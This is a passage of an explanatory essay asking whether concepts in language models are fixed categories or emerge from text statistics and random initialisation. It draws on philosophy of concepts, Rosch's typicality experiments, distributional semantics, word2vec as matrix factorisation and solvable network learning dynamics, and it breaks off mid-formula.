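# Are concepts in language models fixed categories, or do they emerge from statistics and chance?

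## What is being claimed, and what would fixed categories be?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before training, the numbers inside the model are random and its output is gibberish. After training, it can sort words into animals and tools, give the month after March, and rank "parliament" closer in meaning to "senate" than to "parchment". Psychologists credit a person who does such things with concepts, but it is much less clear what to credit the model with. It may have learned categories that exist independently of it, or it may have formed categories that could easily have come out differently.

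Philosophers disagree even about what human concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main answers: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats), or an abstract object that exists whether or not anyone thinks of it. For most purposes, a concept can be loosely defined as whatever lets a person or a model treat different things or words as the same in kind. This definition covers a human concept, the meaning of a word in a language, and a pattern of numbers inside a model, but a finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

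### What designers specify

Software first splits text into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding. This is a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Other numbers determine how the model combines the embeddings of a passage, layer by layer, into representations. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside the model when it processes a word in its context. The word "bank" starts from the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan, but it can end up with different representations.

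All these adjustable numbers, including the embeddings, are called weights. Engineers first set them to random values, and a single number called the seed determines which values. At this stage, the point for "Tuesday" is no closer to "Wednesday" than to "walrus", except by chance.

During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The formula has no term for meaning, but "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are surrounded by much the same words, so an adjustment that improves predictions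 for one tends to improve them for the other, and their vectors grow alike.

Designers choose a model's vocabulary (usually with the help of another program that counts letter sequences), its training text, its training objective and its architecture, meaning the number of layers and the rules by which information passes between them. Most companies later add human feedback, in which people compare or write answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind that people preferred. Nobody supplies a list of meanings, such as a file recording that a walrus is an animal or that there are twelve months in a year.

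"Nobody writes in the meanings" is true of the programmers, but not of everyone whose judgements or writing are used in training. A rater who marks an answer down because it gives medical advice has applied the category "medical advice", and training passes that judgement on to the model. The training text also includes many dictionaries and encyclopedias, where someone has written that a walrus is an animal.

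### Four claims in one

The thesis that a model's concepts emerge from statistics and chance runs together four claims, any of which could be true while another is false:

1. Nobody builds the categories in.
2. The categories arise from the statistics of text, in particular from which words turn up near which others.
3. Chance affects which categories arise.
4. The result is not unique: more than one set of concepts fits the same text, or the same trained network, equally well.

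The first claim, that engineers don't build concepts into these systems, is close to a description of how the systems are made, at least before human feedback. But it does little to settle whether the concepts are fixed categories, because a system can detect things that exist independently of it without having them built in, as a telescope does with the moons of Jupiter.

The second claim could be false even if the first is true, for instance if concepts turned out to come mostly from human feedback. It could also be true without counting against fixed categories. Perhaps text has the statistics it does because animals and months really exist, and people's writing reflects that.

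The third claim is also separate. A random start can lead to different outcomes only if there is more than one place to end up. Rain falls on a hillside at random, but if the hillside drains into one lake, every drop ends up there. The fourth claim could be true even if chance played no part. Two researchers given copies of the same trained network may divide its workings into different but equally good sets of concepts.

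### Three kinds of noise, and two ways of being unsettled

"Chance" in the third claim, which researchers often call "noise", covers three things. The first is the random starting weights, which differ between training runs that use the same text but different seeds. The second is chance variation in the sample of text. For example, one web crawl may include a forum about okapis that another misses. The third is irregular variation in how people use a word. The same person may call an olive a fruit one week and deny it two weeks later.

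The same remedies do not work for all of these. An engineer can hold the starting weights constant by reusing a seed, though the choice of seed remains arbitrary. More text reduces sampling error but not the disagreement about olives, because a million speakers who disagree only yield a very precise estimate of how much they disagree.

The fourth claim is also ambiguous between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Something is underdetermined when a given body of evidence leaves it open. For example, a photograph of a man from the waist up doesn't show what colour his shoes are, though they do have a colour. Something is indeterminate when no fact settles it. Even if surveyors measured a borderline hill to the millimetre, they would find no fact that settles whether it is a mountain.

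*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis 1999) discusses whether carpets are furniture. It feels wrong to say no, because people buy carpets in furniture stores and install them along with the couches, but it also feels wrong to say yes. This discomfort might show that there is no answer, or that there is one and people have no good access to it, and it can be hard to tell which. The claim that a model has no unique set of concepts is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model's outputs don't reveal which concepts it has, or that there is no fact about which concepts it has. The second reading is far stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

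### Theories of fixed categories

A fixed semantic category would have the same identity and boundaries no matter who learned it, from which sample of data, or in what context. Several quite different theories imply that such categories exist.

The oldest account of fixed categories relies on definitions. According to *The Classical Theory of Concepts* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory holds that every complex concept has an analysis that gives individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for falling under it. These conditions must hold across all possible worlds, not just for the cases that happen to exist. The standard example is BACHELOR (capitals mark a concept rather than a word), which is analyzed as adult, male and unmarried, so something is a bachelor if and only if it meets all three conditions.

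The theory lasted as long as it did because the same components explain how someone acquires a concept (by assembling them), how someone applies it (by checking for each one), and what it refers to (whatever satisfies them). The theory also allows for some vagueness. BLACK CAT has an obvious definition in terms of BLACK and CAT, and if some animals are between black and grey, the definition is vague to exactly the extent that the concept is.

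Definitions must eventually rely on meanings that are not themselves defined, and the linguist Anna Wierzbicka has proposed a list of them. Recent versions contain about sixty-five "semantic primes", such as I, YOU, SOMEONE, GOOD, WANT and KNOW. She holds that these meanings cannot be explained in simpler terms, that every human language can express them, and that all other meanings are paraphrases built from them. This version of the fixed view is unusually open to refutation, since a single well-documented language with no way to express one of the primes would count against it.

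Another version holds that the fixed part is innate. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that children begin with a small innate stock of core concepts, including object, number and agent, which later learning builds on. The general case for innateness draws heavily on Noam Chomsky's argument that children end up knowing more about their language's grammar than the evidence they hear could teach them, so something must be innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fiona Cowie replied that every induction goes beyond its data, and nobody wants to posit a special innate disposition for each one. Carey also thinks that children sometimes rebuild their concepts thoroughly, as when they come to separate weight from density and air from nothing, so she does not treat all concepts as fixed.

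Sense inventories are another version of fixed categories. The best known is WordNet, a database of English in which lexicographers grouped words into sets of synonyms, one set per sense, and linked the sets by relations such as "is a kind of", so that a chain leads from "walrus" up to "animal". It lists ten senses for the noun "bank", with the financial institution and the building it occupies as two of them. As a theory of meaning, this is the weakest of these accounts, because editors chose the boundaries and other dictionaries draw them elsewhere. WordNet is very convenient as an answer key, but its answers reflect those editors' choices.

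On the most uncompromising view, concepts are abstract objects. Christopher Peacocke, who defends this view, points out that there may be concepts humans will never acquire, perhaps because the sun will expand and kill everyone first. If that makes sense, then learners never create concepts, and training could at most enable a network to possess one. Critics ask how a mind can "grasp", to use the usual metaphor, something that stands outside cause and effect.

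### The evidence against sharp definitions

The classical theory's worst problem is its poor record of finding definitions. For example, knowledge was long defined as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged this definition in 1963, and after decades of work philosophers still have not agreed on a replacement.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein found no feature common to all games, though people use the word "game" without trouble. Many games have winners, but a child bouncing a ball against a wall wins nothing. Many take skill, but some depend on luck. Wittgenstein found only "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", which he compared to the resemblances in a family, where two cousins share a nose and two others a way of walking.

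The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested this in experiments. In 1973 she asked people to rate how good an example of a category each item was, from 1 for the best to 7 for the worst. Among fruits, apples scored 1.3, plums 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2, according to figures reproduced by Laurence and Margolis. People gave these ratings readily and largely agreed with each other. The ratings also predicted behaviour on other tasks. People confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than they confirm that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes with typical examples. If being a fruit were simply a matter of meeting a list of conditions, all fruits should meet it equally, and these differences would be hard to explain.

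Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source. They took six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with twenty items in each, ranging from the obvious to the dubious. The vehicles ran from car to elevator. Each of 400 students saw six items, one per category, and had ninety seconds apiece to write down attributes, so twenty students described every item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes that the students had listed elsewhere and that obviously applied. Each attribute received a weight *n*, the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

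*R*(item) = Σ *n*(attribute), taken over all the attributes of the item.

For example, if fourteen of the vehicles have wheels, each of those fourteen gets fourteen points for having wheels. A high score means that an item's attributes are common in its category.

Four of the six categories had exactly one attribute shared by all twenty members, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes were often useless as criteria, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. The rank correlation between family resemblance scores and typicality was high, ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Scores that used the logarithm of each weight, so that common attributes counted for less, gave nearly the same result.

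The experiment also suggests why people expect definitions to exist. Rosch and Mervis report that their subjects kept insisting that all members of a category shared many features, even when they could not think of one that had no counterexamples. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Someone who thinks of cars and trucks on hearing "vehicle" will naturally feel that a definition can be found.

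This work led to the prototype theory, which holds that a concept encodes the properties its members tend to have, and that a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. The 1975 results are limited because they concern broad categories such as furniture and vehicles, which are about as favourable to the hypothesis as any. When the same researchers used pictures of chairs, cars and lamps, they found many more attributes common to all members of a category, although the attributes that were not common to all still predicted typicality. They also conceded that dividing objects into separate attributes might be an "analytic myth".

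A category can lack a definition without being arbitrary. Rosch argued in a later chapter that certain attributes occur together in the perceived world, and that good categories follow this structure. In further experiments, she and Mervis built artificial categories out of letter strings so that they could control which letters overlapped. People found the strings that overlapped most with the rest of their category easier to learn, identified them faster, and judged them more typical, though nobody had told them which strings were typical. In this small-scale human case, typicality emerged from the distribution of attributes, within categories whose membership the experimenters had fixed beforehand.

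### What typicality leaves standing

*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed that Rosch's results do not establish that category membership comes in degrees, with a robin being more of a bird than an ostrich. The study applied Rosch's procedures to categories with definitions everyone knows (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure), alongside the familiar categories of sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable.

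People responded to the definable categories just as they did to the others. They rated 8 a better even number than 34, and they verified good examples faster than bad ones. In a third experiment, new subjects first had to say whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. All of them said that even number was all-or-none, and many said the same of fruit. Yet they still gave graded ratings for every category. Graded ratings therefore cannot by themselves show that a category has graded membership or lacks a definition, because people also give them for even number, which has a definition and all-or-none membership.

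Laurence and Margolis suggest that the ratings measure the signs that something belongs to a category, which people distinguish from what makes it belong. Grey hair, glasses and a fondness for baking are signs of a grandmother, but Tina Turner was a grandmother without them. On this reading, people use prototypes for fast judgements but do not take them to set the category's boundary. Work on children by the psychologist Frank Keil suggests the same. When asked about a dog that surgeons have altered to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog.

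This is a good reply to Rosch's typicality ratings, but not to experiments that asked about membership directly. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had thirty students say yes or no to 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. On clear cases, the students mostly agreed with each other and gave the same answer both times. On intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed more often and changed their own answers more often. According to figures quoted in the essay *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, they reversed themselves on 22 per cent of intermediate items but on fewer than 3 per cent of the best examples and clear non-members, so simple carelessness can't explain the reversals.

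A defender of fixed boundaries can still answer that the line exists and the students couldn't see it. That would be convincing for "even number", because there is a procedure that settles hard cases. Nobody has a procedure for settling whether bookends are furniture, and it is difficult to say what the hidden fact would be. It seems more likely that the boundary of "furniture" is indeterminate, but it does not follow that the boundaries of "dog" or "gold" are too.

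The most ambitious defence gives up definitions altogether. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed it hardest, held that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure. On his view, DOG is the concept of dogs because of a relation between the symbol and dogs in the world, and the beliefs or images that come with it can vary between people without changing what it is about. A clear advantage over definitions is that people who blamed smallpox on evil spirits still count as wrong about smallpox. If their beliefs had defined the concept, they would have been right about something else.

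Fodor's main argument starts from the fact that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. The only explanation anyone has for this is that thoughts are compositional, meaning that the content of a complex thought depends on the contents of its parts and how they fit together. Concepts must therefore combine, and prototypes don't do so reliably. A typical pet is furry and affectionate, and a typical fish is grey and lives in a river, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, whose bright colour comes from neither prototype. Many complex concepts have no prototype at all. Fodor's example was grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists. People can understand this phrase even though nobody has a typical instance in mind.

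Combining prototypes by arithmetic has also proved difficult. Fuzzy set theory gives each thing a degree of membership in a concept, between 0 and 1, and takes the lower of the two degrees when concepts combine. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith considered a striped apple. Suppose it counts as an apple to degree 0.3, and therefore as a non-apple to degree 0.7. The rule then makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.3, when the right answer is surely zero. Prototype theorists have since built better rules, and the dispute continues, but the burden of proof is on them.

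Atomism has its own problems. If DOG has no parts, nobody can learn it by putting parts together, and Fodor for a time accepted that most such concepts must be innate, including CARBURETOR. A network that starts from random numbers and ends up distinguishing carburetors from camshafts is a problem for that conclusion, unless one denies that the network has the concept. Fodor, a long-standing critic of neural-network theories of mind, very likely would have denied it. Atomists must also explain what makes CAT the concept of cats, since whatever connects a thinker to cats also connects that thinker to mammals and to living things. If they can explain this, then fixed categories are compatible with graded ratings, quick and slow responses, and points that lie nearer or farther apart in a model's space, because what fixes the categories is outside the learner.

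## How can counting words produce categories?

Fodor held that whatever fixes a category lies outside the learner. An older line of work in linguistics looks only at words, recording which ones appear near which others. Its central idea, the distributional hypothesis, is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Textbooks usually credit this idea to the American linguist Zellig Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, though both made more careful claims.

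Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of a linguistic element, such as a word, as the sum of all its environments. An environment is the set of elements around it, each in a particular position. His example was "oculist". English speakers can replace it with "eye-doctor" in almost any sentence, apart from oddities like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" fits some of the same sentences, but rarely those about who examines someone's eyes. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", and that larger differences in meaning roughly correspond to larger differences in distribution.

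He did not expect this to yield one tidy set of meanings. He denied that every word has a central meaning or even a coherent range of meanings, since borrowing, sound change and forgotten metaphors can leave unrelated meanings under one word. He also accepted that several descriptions of a language's distributional structure might be equally adequate, which he thought harmless because each could be mapped onto the others. He thought the structure exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes, but that finding out whether it also exists in the speakers takes more than counting.

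In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, Firth (1957) wrote the often-quoted line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" while discussing phrases like "You silly ass!" He held that one of the meanings of "ass" is its regular use with "silly", and that part of the meaning of "cows" shows in "They are milking the cows", since nobody says this of lionesses. But on the same page he warned against treating the words that occur with a word as its whole conceptual meaning. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, point out that computer scientists cite Firth and Harris together although their theories diverge. Harris wanted to describe a language without using anything outside it. Firth started from the situation, including the people present, what they were doing and the objects around them. Training on text alone is therefore much closer to Harris's programme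 than to Firth's.

### Evidence of meaning, or its source?

Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the distributional hypothesis. In the weak version, a word's meaning is a latent (unobserved) variable that shapes the contexts in which people use the word, so those contexts are evidence of the meaning. In the strong version, repeatedly encountering a word in its contexts helps to produce the mental representation of its meaning, so the word's distribution partly constitutes its meaning.

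Someone who believes in fixed categories can accept the weak version, since real categories may shape the writing. The strong version doesn't rule out fixed categories either. Lenci notes that it is compatible with innate principles that guide what a learner extracts from the contexts, and he claims only that distribution partly determines meaning.

Lenci's strong version is about human minds, and it is contested because people also learn by seeing and touching things. For a language model trained only on text, the causal part is hardly disputed, because only the text and the random starting values could have made its vector for "walrus" differ from its vector for "Tuesday". This does not settle whether the vectors count as meaning.

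### From counts to coordinates

Raw counts are a bad measure of company, because words like "the" turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = log [ *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)) ]

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of word *i* and context *j*, *P*(*i*) is the share that contain word *i*, and *P*(*j*) is the share that contain context *j*. If the word and context are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm is positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

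Take an invented text that yields forty pairs, with four words and two contexts:

| Word | Times with "fur" | Times with "wheel" | PMI with "fur" | PMI with "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 1 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| dog | 9 | 1 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| car | 1 | 9 | −2.32 | 0.85 |
| bus | 1 | 9 | −2.32 | 0.85 |

"Cat" appears in 10 of the 40 pairs and "fur" in 20, so we would expect them to appear together 5 times by chance. They appear together 9 times, a ratio of 1.8, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is their PMI, about 0.85. "Cat" and "wheel" appear together once, and we would again expect 5 by chance, so their ratio is 0.2 and their PMI is −2.32.

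A real table has a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every context, so it is far too big to handle easily. Matrix factorization replaces it with two much thinner tables, which give each word and each context a short list of numbers. Multiplying a word's numbers by a context's numbers, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the dot product, which is the recovered value of their cell. If the lists are short, the recovered table is only approximate, so the lists are chosen to keep the errors small.

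In the example, one score for each word and each context already approximates the table well. "Cat" and "dog" score +1, "car" and "bus" −1, "fur" +1 and "wheel" −1. Multiplying a word's score by a context's score and then by 1.58 gives 1.58 for "cat" with "fur" and −1.58 for "cat" with "wheel". Each product is 0.74 higher than the table's entry. These products form the leading component, the best approximation possible with one number per word. Its size, or singular value, is the square root of the sum of its eight squared entries, about 4.5. The remaining −0.74 in every cell is the other component, which has a singular value of about 2.1 and does not distinguish between the four words.

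So the leading component separates the animals from the vehicles, although nobody labelled them and the procedure contains no definition of an animal. The component doesn't name the two groups either. Reversing all the plus and minus signs would give exactly the same table, and the reader recognises one side as animals.

### What word2vec computes

Programs that learn embeddings by prediction don't appear to do anything like this. The best-known is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013. Its most popular version gives each word one vector and each context another. For every real pair in the text, such as "cat" with "fur", it makes *k* fake pairs by joining "cat" to contexts that it draws at random, with common ones more likely. It then adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product for real pairs and lower it for fake ones, without ever computing PMI.

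Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this procedure would end up if it succeeded perfectly. The best dot product for a pair turns out to be the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real. With one fake pair per real one, the toy text contains 9 real pairs of "cat" and "fur" and, on average, 5 fake ones. The odds are 9 to 5, or 1.8, the same ratio as before. In general, for a word vector **w** and a context vector **c**,

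**w** · **c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

Word2vec learns by telling real text from fake. In the ideal case, this implicitly factorizes a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, shifted down by a constant, and so compresses a table of word counts.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. The vectors used in practice are much shorter. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on the English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one fake pair per real pair, its score was 31 per cent away from the optimum when the vectors had 100 numbers, and 7 per cent away when they had 1,000. When the vectors are too short to fit every cell, word2vec allows larger errors on infrequent pairs, whereas the standard algebraic method, singular value decomposition (SVD), gives all cells equal weight.

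Even with a complete table of counts, how close two words are depends on the method of compression. On a standard list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, SVD and word2vec did nearly the same, with their best vectors correlating with the ratings at 0.69 and 0.67. On grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got 63 per cent right and SVD at most 45. Levy and Goldberg also tried two ways of dividing the size of each SVD component between the word vectors and the context vectors. Both recover the same table but put the words at different distances from one another. An even division worked much better on tests of meaning, though they said the theoretical reason was unclear.

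These results are not proofs about large language models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such models as a generalization of the distributional approach, with token embeddings as their lexicon, but they predict from a whole passage in order, which a table of word pairs doesn't record.

### Other contexts, other categories

The contexts in the toy example, "fur" and "wheel", were chosen to divide animals from vehicles. Suppose the contexts are "small" and "large" instead, and that "cat" and "car" each occur 9 times with "small" and once with "large", while "dog" and "bus" each occur once with "small" and 9 times with "large". Every number in the calculation stays the same, but the leading component now groups "cat" with "car" and "dog" with "bus".

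If the table includes all four contexts, the two groupings tie, with singular values of about 4.5 each. The words sit at the corners of a square, and "cat" is exactly as close to "car" as to "dog". Adding "vet" and "engine", with the same counts as "fur" and "wheel", raises the singular value for animals and vehicles to 6.3 and leaves the one for size at 4.5. A grouping dominates when many contexts divide the words in the same way. This is close to Rosch's point that good categories follow attributes that occur together. Cats and dogs share many things, such as vets, tails and fleas, while small things have little in common except their size. A defender of definite categories can fairly object that the example with "small" and "large" depends on ignoring nearly all of the language.

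Still, every real program needs a rule for what counts as a context. The usual rule is a window of a fixed number of words on each side. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) trained word2vec on Wikipedia with windows of five words and of two, and then with grammatical relations instead of a window. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a two-word window connects "discovers" to "Australian" but not to "telescope", while grammatical relations connect it to "telescope" but not to "Australian".

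This changed the nearest neighbours of some words. With the window of five, the words nearest to "Florida" included the Florida cities Gainesville, Jacksonville and Tampa. With grammatical contexts, they were Texas, Louisiana, Georgia and other states. The neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, changed from characters such as Dumbledore and Snape to other schools. For "Turing", the wide window gave terms from the theory of computation, while grammatical contexts gave scientists whose names end in "-ing", probably because the software that tagged parts of speech had made mistakes. But the words nearest to "Batman" were other superheroes under all three rules, and Levy and Goldberg report that many words were as stable as this.

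Other work describes the same trade-off. According to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), large windows capture topic, grouping "dog" with "bark" and "leash", whereas small ones favour words that have a similar function and can replace each other. *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models* (2019) found that as the window grows, a word's nearest neighbours are less likely to share its part of speech.

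Neither result is wrong, since "Florida" is connected with Tampa and is also the same kind of thing as Texas. The window experiments undermine the idea that a text has a single similarity structure, but "US state" could still be a definite category that one way of counting recovers well and another blurs.

### Opposites

Opposites are a harder case for the hypothesis because they appear in similar contexts. Nearly every sentence about hot soup would also make sense about cold soup. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) used a standard measure of how far two words share contexts, and found that strongly contrasting pairs scored far higher than random pairs and also higher than synonyms. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) gives an example from GloVe, another popular embedding program, where the nearest neighbours of "small" include "tiny" and "little" but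 also "large" and "big".

A window count discards much of a word's distribution, so missing the difference between "hot" and "cold" is a less serious failure than it would be if distribution contained no trace of it. Harris's definition included the position of each neighbour, while the usual count lumps all positions together. Phrases such as "from small to large" and "neither hot nor cold" are also part of distribution, and a synonym would sound odd in either ("from small to little"). Firth had already noted that "light" occurs in contrast with "dark" and with "heavy". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) cites earlier work in which a simple word-space model distinguished antonyms from synonyms once it had appropriate features. Systems that also draw on a thesaurus are weaker evidence,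 because a lexicographer has supplied the missing contrast.

Better evidence comes from language models themselves. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) examined three of them with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one kind of information in a model's representations. Overall similarity between representations did not separate antonyms from synonyms, but the probes could pick out antonym pairs with a flat boundary even in small models, and almost perfectly in Llama, a model from Meta. Because the researchers had to give the probes labelled examples, the result shows that the models' representations contain the distinction, but not that the models use it. The models presumably learned it from text. Some of that text will have been dictionaries that give "cold" as the opposite of "hot", but on Harris's definition those sentences are part of the words'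 distribution too.

### Words that hardly occur

Suppose a text yields a million word-context pairs. "Okapi" occurs in only one of them, with the context "Tuesday", which occurs in a hundred. By chance, we would expect the two to occur together 0.0001 times, but they did so once, so their PMI is 13.3, far higher than anything in the toy table. A single coincidence has made "okapi" look strongly associated with "Tuesday". Its PMI with every other context is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

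Practitioners usually replace these infinities, and often all negative values, with zero. Levy and Goldberg defend this intuitively, arguing that people easily associate "snow" with "Canada" but would hardly think to mention that "desert" doesn't go with it. Replacing the values with zero makes the table usable, but the inflated positive values remain.

Data can be severely short even for fairly common words. In one test in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), a vocabulary in the low thousands produces a table of about six million cells. If a whole document counts as context, the 363 documents yield roughly eighty million pairs, or about thirteen per cell. With a window of five, they yield only a few million, or about one per cell at best. With so few pairs, embeddings from direct factorization grew noisier, while word2vec's showed no clear trend, so the harm depends partly on how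 a method handles sparse data.

More text reduces this sampling noise but also introduces new rare words. Harris conceded that we can only roughly estimate which words often appear with a given word, and can learn almost nothing about those that rarely do. The sample therefore doesn't contain enough evidence to settle what "okapi" means, though a zoologist would say the word clearly has a definite meaning.

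### Does distribution miss meaning, or does the count miss distribution?

Most of these failures come from the counting, and Lenci's other complaints about the models of 2008 seem to have a similar source. Driving a car implies driving a vehicle, but not the reverse. Distance in a space can't express this because it is the same in both directions. The contexts themselves may still be asymmetrical, since people may say nearly everything about vehicles that they say about cars, and a good deal more. Likewise, adding up the word vectors gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same meaning because addition ignores the word order in the text.

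One of his examples seems to point to a more basic problem. A study by Marco Baroni and Lenci found that distributional models had trouble with an object's parts and its typical colour, such as the yellow of a banana. A natural explanation is that writers seldom state what every reader already knows. If the information were missing from the text entirely, no better way of counting words could recover it. Today's chatbots get the colour of bananas right, so it can't have been missing altogether, although many of them have also trained on pictures.

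If every failure can be blamed on the count, the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that any difference in meaning leaves some trace in how people use words, and it is hard to imagine what would refute that. It becomes testable when someone specifies the contexts and the measure beforehand. The simplest specification, nearby words and overall similarity, has been tested and is inadequate for opposites. It is enough to separate cats from cars, however, so an unlabelled grouping needs neither a definition nor an innate category of animals. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the grouping is a discovery or an invention, because that depends on why "fur" appeared near "cat".

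## How do categories form in a network that starts from random weights?

The calculation that separated cats from cars started with a complete table of counts. A neural network has no such table and starts from random weights, so what it ends up learning could depend on those weights. But for a few simple networks, researchers can solve the equations of learning exactly and work out what the network has learned at any point in training.

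### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed why a network would do the same. The paper's network has two layers of weights. The first turns an item, such as a canary, into a pattern of numbers, and the second turns that pattern into predictions about the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. After each example, the training program adjusts both layers to reduce the squared error. Because the network only multiplies and adds, a single layer of weights could compute everything it can, and the extra layer changes only how the network learns.

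A slightly tidied version of their example has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The table of items and properties has four components. The strongest, with a singular value of 2.65, is what all four items share. The next, with a singular value of 1.73, separates animals from plants. The last two, each with a singular value of 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The split between animals and plants is stronger than these finer splits because more properties differ between the two groups than within either one.

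If the starting weights are close to zero, every component starts out tiny. The training program changes each layer by an amount proportional to the weights in the other layer, so while both are near zero, neither moves much. As one grows, the other grows faster. A component therefore grows like money at compound interest, with its singular value setting the interest rate. A component of strength *s* that starts at a tiny size ε is almost fully learned after a time of about

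*t* = (1/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

in units that depend on the size of the training steps. If ε is 0.001, the network separates animals from plants at about 4.3 and the canary from the salmon at about 6.9. With a single layer of weights nothing compounds, and the same two distinctions would arrive at about 7.5 and 6.9, so the broad one would have no advantage.

Learning the distinctions in this order causes temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only what all four items share, its prediction that a salmon can fly is 0.25, because one of the four items flies. After it separates animals from plants, the prediction rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. The prediction falls to zero only when the network separates the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who believe that worms have bones, even though they have never seen a worm with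 bones.

The result also holds for larger datasets with a branching structure. Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing features down a family tree with occasional random mutations, and they proved that broader branches have larger singular values. But the tree existed before the network did, so someone who believes in fixed categories can say that the network found them, in an order that depends on how many features each category organizes.

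### When a real category goes unlearned

Rosch and Mervis could calculate how typical a car was because they had already decided which items were vehicles. Without that decision, the problem is circular, because identifying a category's members requires knowing which features matter, which in turn depends on knowing the members. The network avoids this problem by learning both together. Each component gives every item a score, which Saxe and colleagues treat as its typicality, and every feature a weight. The statistics of the whole data set determine both the scores and the weights.

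It doesn't always succeed. Suppose a category consists of *K*ₒ items out of *N*ₒ, which tend to share *K*_f features out of *N*_f. A member has each of these features with probability *p*, while features turn up elsewhere by accident with probability *q*. For large sets of data, everything depends on one number, the category's coherence:

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

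If *C* is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. For example, suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and *p* and *q* make the part in square brackets equal 1. A category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it.

The noise here is chance variation in the data, and it counts against a simple version of the fixed view. The thirty items are just as much a category as the forty in the process that generated the data. So even where definite categories exist, a learner may learn only some of them, and which ones depends on the sample's size and what else it contains.

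### A solvable version of word2vec

Text doesn't come with neat lists of properties like those for canaries. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found equations of nearly the same form in a simplified word2vec. Its vectors are always too short to reproduce the whole table of word counts, so the researchers wanted to know which compressed version it learns.

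They made three simplifications. They gave each word a single vector for its roles as word and as context. They replaced the penalty with an approximation that is accurate when dot products are small. And they weighted the training pairs so that an error in any cell of the table costs the same. With these changes, training is equivalent to making the dot products match a target table as closely as possible. In its simplest form, the entry for words *i* and *j* is

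*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

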